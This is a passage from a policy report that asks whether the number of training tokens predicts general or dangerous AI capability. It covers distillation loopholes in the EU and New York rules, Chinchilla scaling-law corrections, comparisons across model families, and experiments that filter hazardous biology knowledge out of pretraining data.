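For the *s1* model, choosing examples well mattered more than having many. It did about as well with 1,000 selected examples as with all 59,000, and much better than with 1,000 chosen at random. However, *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that results kept improving as researchers enlarged a set of distilled reasoning examples to 1.2 million.

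Erben and colleagues cite an earlier case in which fine-tuning on synthetic maths problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school-level test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. They caution that small models trained this way seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of larger ones.

### New abilities or existing ones?

A common objection is that small datasets only draw out abilities the model already had. If so, most of those abilities came from the large pre-training dataset, and a token count would still measure the right thing.

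*LIMO* contains good evidence for this. An older Qwen model of the same size, but with weaker pre-training, solved only about 10% of the AIME problems after training on the same examples. The thousand or so examples were effective because the newer model already knew a lot of mathematics.

The one-example result is also smaller than it first appears. The starting model often lost marks for presenting its answers in the wrong format, and a later version of the paper attributes only 8.6 percentage points of the 37.6-point gain to anything beyond correcting this. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards gave little or no benefit to models from other families.

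The test itself may partly explain this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, which suggests that they were in its training data.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training had therefore mostly made correct answers more likely and had not created the ability to find them.

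Longer reinforcement learning may give a model new abilities. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after more than 2,000 training steps on 136,000 varied problems, a small model could solve some types of task that it had previously failed no matter how many attempts it was given. This is not evidence that training on one example is enough to add abilities.

Distillation is a clearer exception. Yue and colleagues found that distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, because the student learned new ways of reasoning from the teacher. The objection is therefore fairly strong for the one-example result and much weaker for the distilled DeepSeek models.

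Training that only draws out existing abilities still matters for safety, because a model that gives a correct answer once in 200 attempts is much less useful to most people than one that does so every time. A threshold based on pre-training data would treat the two models as equal. That is acceptable for an initial filter only if later tests include a serious effort to draw out what the model can do.

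### Counting text from reinforcement learning

The number of outside examples is a poor measure of how much text a model processes in reinforcement learning. In the one-example experiment, each training step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. A thousand steps would produce about a million attempts, or about a billion tokens if each attempt were 1,000 tokens long.

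AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is a more extreme case. It learned entirely by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on it. They would count both, since the value of the moves depended on the program's state at the time.

A token threshold should also count text the model writes during reinforcement learning if the developer uses it to update the model. Otherwise, a developer could use most of its compute on this stage and report almost no data. The count can still mislead, because a model might write 100,000 tokens in one attempt and receive a single score for all of them. Those tokens may teach it far less than the same amount of ordinary text, so a regulator should ask for a separate total for reinforcement learning.

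### Distillation in the law

Distillation can leave a capable model unregulated under a compute threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a company that trains a large teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled student that falls below. Their two proposed remedies are to regulate the student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, and to lower the threshold for distilled models in line with the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten. For the EU, that would mean a threshold of 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25.

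The factor of ten is uncertain. Much of the evidence concerns how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and some of it comes from BERT-era language models, which are tiny by current standards. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Regulating every student of a large teacher has a different drawback, because it could cover a university group that fine-tunes a small model on a thousand answers.

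New York tried a version of the first remedy. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This minimum would have protected small projects but also exempted a model like *s1*, whose fine-tuning used about seven hours of chip time. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause when New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Maldonado adds that techniques such as distillation can leave models with identical capabilities under different rules.

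In the EU, the Commission could designate a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but a low token or compute total would give it little reason to examine the model.

Distillation has since become a subject of dispute between governments. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as standard practice. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with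 the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The published experiments fit the second account somewhat better. They show that distillation can improve a model a lot, but that the same examples do little for a model with weak pre-training. A company has to do that pre-training itself. The experiments can't settle the question, because they don't show how much output from American models the six companies used.

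A token threshold would not help settle it either, since a few billion distilled tokens barely change a total of many trillions. Knowing which models produced the data would be more informative. The EU's disclosure template already includes questions on whether providers created synthetic data for training, including through distillation, and which general-purpose models they used to do so.

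## Does the amount of data predict general capability?

Even if regulators agree on how to count repeated and synthetic tokens, a threshold is useful only if models with higher counts tend to be more capable. Among recent models with published figures, the token count is a poor guide to which are the most capable. More data improves a model of a given size, but developers often train large and small models on the same dataset, and a very small model remains weak however much text it processes.

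### The scaling law

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate the result of a large training run in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters (P in the earlier formulas) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

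- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training.

The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns. More data reduces only the data term. Even with unlimited data, the loss would not fall below E + A/N^α, so the number of parameters limits how far adding data can lower the loss.

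Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind based the formula on more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most additional compute should go into size. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of data to C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. The difference is large over a thousandfold increase in compute:

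| Estimate | Increase in parameters | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

Developers followed the first estimate for a while, and if they had continued, token counts would have been a poor measure of the scale of a training run. GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and their developers trained all three on about 300 billion tokens. The largest model of the period, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens.

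Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher. Because both models used the same compute, this is good evidence that data matters.

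*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, and many of their models were so small that these parameters made up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under the same conditions, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for model size, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported in 2020.

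The Chinchilla formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which their other two methods supported. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants made the fit worse.

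| Constant | Original fit (unrounded) | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The corrected fit gives a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the model sizes in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used.

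For a data threshold, the correction matters most at high token counts. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.072 with the original constants and 0.032 with the corrected ones, so a developer at that level has less than half as much to gain from more data as the original fit implied.

### A small model with 36 trillion tokens

The European Commission's Model C has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the same as Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, states that all models in the family, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens.

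Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 675 times as many parameters but 15.6 trillion training tokens, less than half as many. For Qwen3-0.6B, the corrected formula gives

1.817 + 482.0 ÷ (6 × 10^8)^0.348 + 2,085.4 ÷ (3.6 × 10^13)^0.366 ≈ 2.27.

The table shows the same calculation for three other models, using unrounded constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
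| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 0.427 | 0.023 | 2.27 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 0.107 | 0.023 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 0.044 | 0.031 | 1.89 |

Qwen3-0.6B was trained on more than twice as much data as Llama 3.1 405B. The extra data lowers its predicted loss by only 0.008, while its smaller size raises it by 0.382. The net difference of 0.37 means that, on average, Llama 3.1 405B would give the correct next token a probability about 45% higher. A threshold of 20 trillion training tokens would cover Qwen3-0.6B and exempt Llama 3.1 405B.

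More data could hardly help Qwen3-0.6B. Its predicted loss is 2.27, and even unlimited data would only lower that to 2.24. A model with 7 billion parameters should reach 2.27 after about 43 billion tokens, using less than an eight-hundredth of the data and about a seventieth of the compute that Qwen3-0.6B used. Data volume and compute therefore both overstate the capability of such a heavily trained small model.

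These numbers are rough because they come from applying the formula far outside the range of the experiments it was fitted to. The longest of those runs used 500 billion tokens, and the largest model had 16 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on 72 times as many tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has 25 times as many parameters. *Skaling* (2026) compares several scaling laws on published sets of training runs, and in one set the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large well outside the fitted range as inside it.

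The constants also reflect DeepMind's text, tokenizer and training methods of 2022. Alibaba and Meta used different ones, so measured losses should not be expected to match these figures exactly. The ranking of the two models is much more reliable. It depends mainly on the size term for 600 million parameters, which is within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and the original constants give nearly the same gap (losses of 2.18 and 1.81).

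### Families trained on the same data

Model families offer a more direct test. If a developer trains models of several sizes on the same dataset, the amount of data can't explain why some perform better than others.

*BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand the connections between parts of a text, includes results for six Qwen3 models. These are the scores on three of its datasets, with the models' reasoning mode switched on:

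| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.6 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.6 | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2 | 38.0 | 31.5 |

The largest Qwen3 model scores at least about twice as high as the smallest, although both were pre-trained on the same 36 trillion tokens. Their post-training differed somewhat, since Alibaba distilled larger models into the smaller ones. This probably narrowed the gap, because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes distillation as more effective than reinforcement learning.

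*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on roughly 15 trillion tokens each, but they score 115.5, 125.5 and 129.1 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. The 13.6-point gap between the smallest and largest is well over the 8 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

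The research group EleutherAI designed its Pythia models to compare models of different sizes trained on the same data. It trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, in the same order. The larger models generally perform better.

Larger models don't always score higher either. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium has 14 billion parameters, almost twice as many as Phi-3-small, and both trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens, but Phi-3-medium scores 120.8 on the index and Phi-3-small scores 121.3. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, but Maverick scores slightly higher, 133.1 against 130.6, possibly because it has 400 billion parameters in total and Scout has 109 billion. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons.

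### The case for data volume

The evidence looks much better for data volume when model size stays roughly constant and the years change. Meta released models of two similar sizes in three successive generations:

| Generation | Small model: tokens | Small model: index | Large model: tokens | Large model: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023), 7B and 65B | 1 trillion | 95.6 | 1.4 trillion | 109.3 |
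| Llama 2 (July 2023), 7B and 70B | 2 trillion | 98.0 | 2 trillion | 113.1 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024), 8B and 70B | 15 trillion | 115.9 | 15 trillion | 122.7 |

The small model gained 20 points and the large one 13, while the amount of data rose more than tenfold. Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B, which is nearly nine times its size. Epoch AI estimates that the two used similar amounts of training compute (7.2 × 10^23 and 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP), so a compute threshold would barely distinguish them, while a token threshold would rank the better model higher.

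The same trend holds across the industry. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, a 120-fold increase, and the newer models are far more capable. Ranking models by token count over that period would have put them in roughly the right order of capability.

Data doesn't account for all of the gains, because developers also improved their filtering, architectures and post-training. Llama 3.1 70B scores 125.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scores 127.5, almost 5 points above Llama 3 70B, although Meta pre-trained all three models on about 15 trillion tokens.

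The trend over time is also of limited use to a regulator. A threshold has to separate the most capable models of a given year from the rest, but developers train models of very different sizes on similar amounts of data in the same year. A 10-trillion-token threshold in 2024 would have separated Llama 3 from Llama 2, but not Llama 3 8B from Llama 3 70B.

### The rising ratio of tokens to parameters

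Few developers now keep to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less per generated token, so a company with many users can save money by training a small model on far more tokens per parameter.

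Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio. The figures that Epoch AI collected for individual models show how uneven this has been:

| Model | Release | Tokens per active parameter |
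|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 484 |

A fixed token threshold therefore covers smaller models as the ratio of tokens to parameters rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 750 billion parameters and need about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 400 tokens per parameter, it would have 37.5 billion active parameters and need about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth as much. At Qwen3-0.6B's ratio of 60,000, it would have 250 million parameters.

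Raising the legal threshold every few years would not account for the variation among models released in the same year. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-32B came out two months apart, and their ratios of training tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 14.

### Data quality

Chinchilla and the Llama generations suggest that the volume of training data affects performance, but better data can make up for a great deal of missing volume. Microsoft's claim that quality, not volume, drives performance is therefore partly right.

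*DataComp-LM*, which introduced the DCLM dataset, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of carefully filtered web text. The model scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored only 2 percentage points higher, at 66%, after training on 15 trillion tokens, almost six times as much data.

Microsoft's own Phi models, trained on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, fit the same pattern. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the same figures as the Commission's Model A. It scores 116.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, scores 131.2, slightly above Llama 3.1 405B.

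The index probably overstates the Phi models' capability somewhat. Synthetic exercises can resemble test questions, and Epoch AI warns that the index may overestimate models whose developers optimize for particular benchmarks. Few people would choose Phi-4 over Llama 3.1 405B for a task that needs broad factual knowledge. But some of the gain is likely real, since filtering also helped in the DCLM experiment, which used ordinary web text.

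Alibaba's last two generations allow a more detailed comparison. Qwen3 had twice as many training tokens as Qwen2.5, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that its models match Qwen2.5 models of roughly twice the size. Halving the size and doubling the data leaves compute about the same, so compute alone would have predicted a tie. The scores before post-training are not really tied, though:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B (18 trillion tokens) | Qwen2.5-72B (18 trillion tokens) | Qwen3-32B (36 trillion tokens) |
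|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.3 | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions, more reasoning) | 55.1 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| MATH | 57.7 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 66.3 | 65.9 | 72.1 |

When Alibaba doubled the training data for its 32-billion-parameter model, the MMLU score barely changed but the MMLU-Pro score rose by more than 10 points. The scaling law predicts that the extra tokens would lower the loss by less than 0.01, which seems too little to explain the jump. The kind of data Alibaba added is a likelier cause. It used about 5 trillion tokens in a separate training stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Changes in architecture and training methods may also have helped.

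Data quality also affects how much data a developer should use. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Two developers with the same compute could therefore make equally sensible choices but report quite different token counts, with the lower count coming from the developer with better data.

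### Testing three cut-offs

A simple test is to check which recent models with known token counts a threshold would have picked out. The table lists 13 models, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. The compute and index figures are Epoch AI's from May 2026, and the developers disclosed the amounts of pre-training data.

| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | Index |
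|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 | 32 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 36 | 22 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 23 | 32 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 14.8 | 37 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 37 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
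| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 22 | 17 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 10 | 14 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 | 27 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 17 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 72 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 15 | 8 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115.5 |

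The figure for Kimi K2.5 is the sum of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train its base model, Kimi K2, and about 15 trillion tokens of further training. The figure for GLM-4.7 is the one its developer gave for GLM-4.5, which has the same estimated compute.

Suppose the regulator wants to catch models that score at least 140, halfway between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Five of the 13 models score that high. A false negative is one of these five that was trained on fewer tokens than the threshold, and a false positive is one of the other eight that was trained on more.

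| Threshold | False negatives | False positives | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 0 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 1 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 13 |
| 30 trillion tokens | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 9 of 13 |

None of these thresholds works well. The 10-trillion threshold misses no capable models because it covers almost every model. The 30-trillion threshold classifies the most models correctly, but its total of nine is only one more than a rule covering no models would get. It also misses three of the five capable models, and misses are the more serious kind of error for an initial filter.

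The results at 15 trillion depend heavily on small differences in token count. Five models have between 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens, and their scores range from 115.5 to 145.6, almost the full range of the table. A different tokenizer could move any of them across the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B is counted as just above 15 trillion and Phi-4 as just below 10 trillion. If Phi-4 were counted as just above 10 trillion, the lowest threshold would cover all 13 models.

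Compute predicts the index no better than token count in this sample. The rank correlation with the index is about 0.3 for tokens and 0.2 for compute, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it has the second-lowest score.

All five models above 140 came out in May 2025 or later and are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other eight came out earlier and are not reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, so most of the 9-point difference between them probably comes from post-training. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024,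 compared with 6 points a year for other models. A count of pre-training tokens does not capture the gains from training models to reason.

### What the undisclosed models could change

The sample leaves out two important groups. One is very small models trained on very large datasets. Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of small ones is patchy, and its data has no score for Qwen3-0.6B. That model and Qwen3-1.7B would almost certainly be false positives at all three thresholds. The test therefore understates how many weak models a token threshold would cover.

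The other group is the one regulators care about most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish exact token counts for their leading models, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of them. Meta has also stopped being a useful source, since its newest model in the data, Muse Spark, has no compute figure either. All five companies had a model that scored higher than anything in the table:

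| Developer | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 |

The highest threshold would catch a respectable seven of the ten capable models if all five missing models had more than 30 trillion training tokens, but only two if all five had fewer. The published ranges are too broad to narrow this down, because "more than 10 trillion" is consistent with both.

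The bias may also affect the measured correlation between data and capability. Most of the models in the table come from companies that release their weights, and many of these companies train on similar amounts of public text. The true correlation could be stronger than 0.3 if closed developers use far more data, or weaker if they rely more on post-training and better data. The AI Office would need the closed developers' figures, which it can request, before it could choose a sensible token threshold.

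## Does the amount of data predict dangerous capabilities?

A token count predicts dangerous capabilities even less well than general ones, because two models trained on the same number of tokens can learn very different things. In one experiment, researchers removed about two-thirds of a model's measurable knowledge of hazardous biology by replacing less than a tenth of its training documents. The number of tokens stayed the same, and general test scores barely changed. Token count is probably an even weaker predictor of a model's ability to hack or work autonomously.

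### From tokens to a specific danger

A regulator who uses the number of training tokens to predict danger assumes that more tokens make a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous in some particular way, such as by helping with a biological attack.

The first link, between training tokens and general capability, is weak, with a correlation of about 0.3 among the 13 models compared in the previous section. Suppose the second link, between general capability and a test of hazardous knowledge, is strong, with a correlation of 0.8. If tokens affect the test score only through general capability, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between tokens and the test score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The 0.8 is invented and the 0.3 is very uncertain, but under these assumptions, any imperfect second link makes tokens a worse predictor of the test score than of general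 capability.

The content of training data can also affect danger more directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some types of data, such as virology papers, are disproportionately responsible for potentially dangerous capabilities. A token count does not distinguish these papers from other text of the same length.

Capability tests measure only part of the danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the best performers on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model must classify all of them correctly, so random guessing would succeed between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024. A high score is therefore good evidence of knowledge, but according to the report, the test doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Most of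 the evidence below has the same limit.

### Changing the content but not the amount

The best way to separate the effect of content from the effect of volume is to train two models on equal amounts of text, with a dangerous subject removed from one model's data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They listed 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats, and their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of them. To keep the totals equal, they trained the filtered models for slightly more than one epoch.

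The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats. A model can score 46% on the original version by always choosing the longest answer, so they used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Guessing should score 25% on both.

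The strictest filter lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4% on the first version and from 36.3% to 24.4% on the second, which is about the level of guessing. On average, the model lost two-thirds of its margin above guessing. A milder filter for the last 50 billion tokens, which used a classifier to keep harmless documents, protected almost as well. It also raised the average general score from 56.1% to 57.9%, but most of that gain came from a single reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

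Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each document with a classifier and removed those above a cut-off. They started from a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the 2.9-point drop is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. That lead was small, so accuracy had little room to fall.

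Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version the model could still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other a placeholder replaced them.

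| Experiment | Largest model | Training tokens | Share removed | Score on the removed subject | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | 8.4% of pre-training documents | 39.7% to 29.9% (guessing: 25%) | Average of four tests: 56.1% to 55.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing: 25%) | No significant drop |
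| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | About 36 billion (estimated) | 3% to 50% of tokens in a test on smaller models | Near guessing on two medical exams | Slightly lower in biology, unchanged in other subjects |

The 36 billion figure is based on an assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which Rathi and Radford appear to use when they call a model compute-optimal. They don't report what share of tokens they removed for their largest models.

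On medical text, the largest model with placeholders predicted only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. If the smaller model also had 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 84 times fewer parameters and training tokens. On that assumption, the larger model, trained on 36 billion tokens, predicted medical text only as well as a model with 22 million parameters trained on about 430 million tokens.

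The number of processed tokens would not reflect any of this. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately kept it equal, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments a placeholder takes the position of the word it replaces. The number of unique tokens would fall a little, by perhaps 8% for the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* if the removed documents were of average length. A developer with 16 trillion tokens who removed that share without replacing it would have about 14.7 trillion left and fall below a 15-trillion-token threshold. If the developer replaced the removed text, the total would stay above the threshold, but the model would contain just as little knowledge of the subject.

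### How much dangerous text is enough?

A subject can make up a tiny share of a dataset and still greatly affect what a model knows. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each subject was about 0.25% of the total. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be 37.5 billion tokens, and removing it would lower the count only to 14.96 trillion.

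The researchers scored each filtered model by the fraction of the original training that an unfiltered model would need to predict text equally well. Filtered models scored 0.99 on general text, so they lost almost nothing there. But when the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the filter missed much of the specialist text. The models still scored 0.85 on the subjects the filter was meant to remove, so removing half of the relevant text doesn't remove half of the knowledge.

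Rathi and Radford similarly found that filtering became about ten times less effective when they started it only after 40% of training. A law that counted dangerous tokens instead of all tokens would therefore have its own problem, because the first part of the relevant text contributes far more than the last.

There is still a reasonable case for using data volume as a proxy. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, so it did learn more about the subject as it trained on more text. An unfiltered web dataset also contains more dangerous text as it grows. If the strictest filter still caught 8.4% of the text, it would catch about 1.3 trillion tokens in a dataset of 15 trillion, although much of that would be harmless biology. Among developers who don't filter, a larger token count probably does mean more hazardous knowledge, at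 least for models of similar size.

Some developers filter their training data, but outsiders seldom know how much. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI stated in the model card for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, that it had filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes model cards for often omitting the amount of data filtered. It cites a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. A developer's statement that it has filtered its data is therefore not enough to predict what knowledge the model contains.

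The content of training data seems to matter more as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between those trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on other subjects. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, whereas larger models also learn facts specific to a subject.

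If the trend continues, token counts will be most misleading for the largest models, but it may not. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. The models in these studies are all far smaller than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues put each of their training runs at about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

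### Facts, skills and information supplied later

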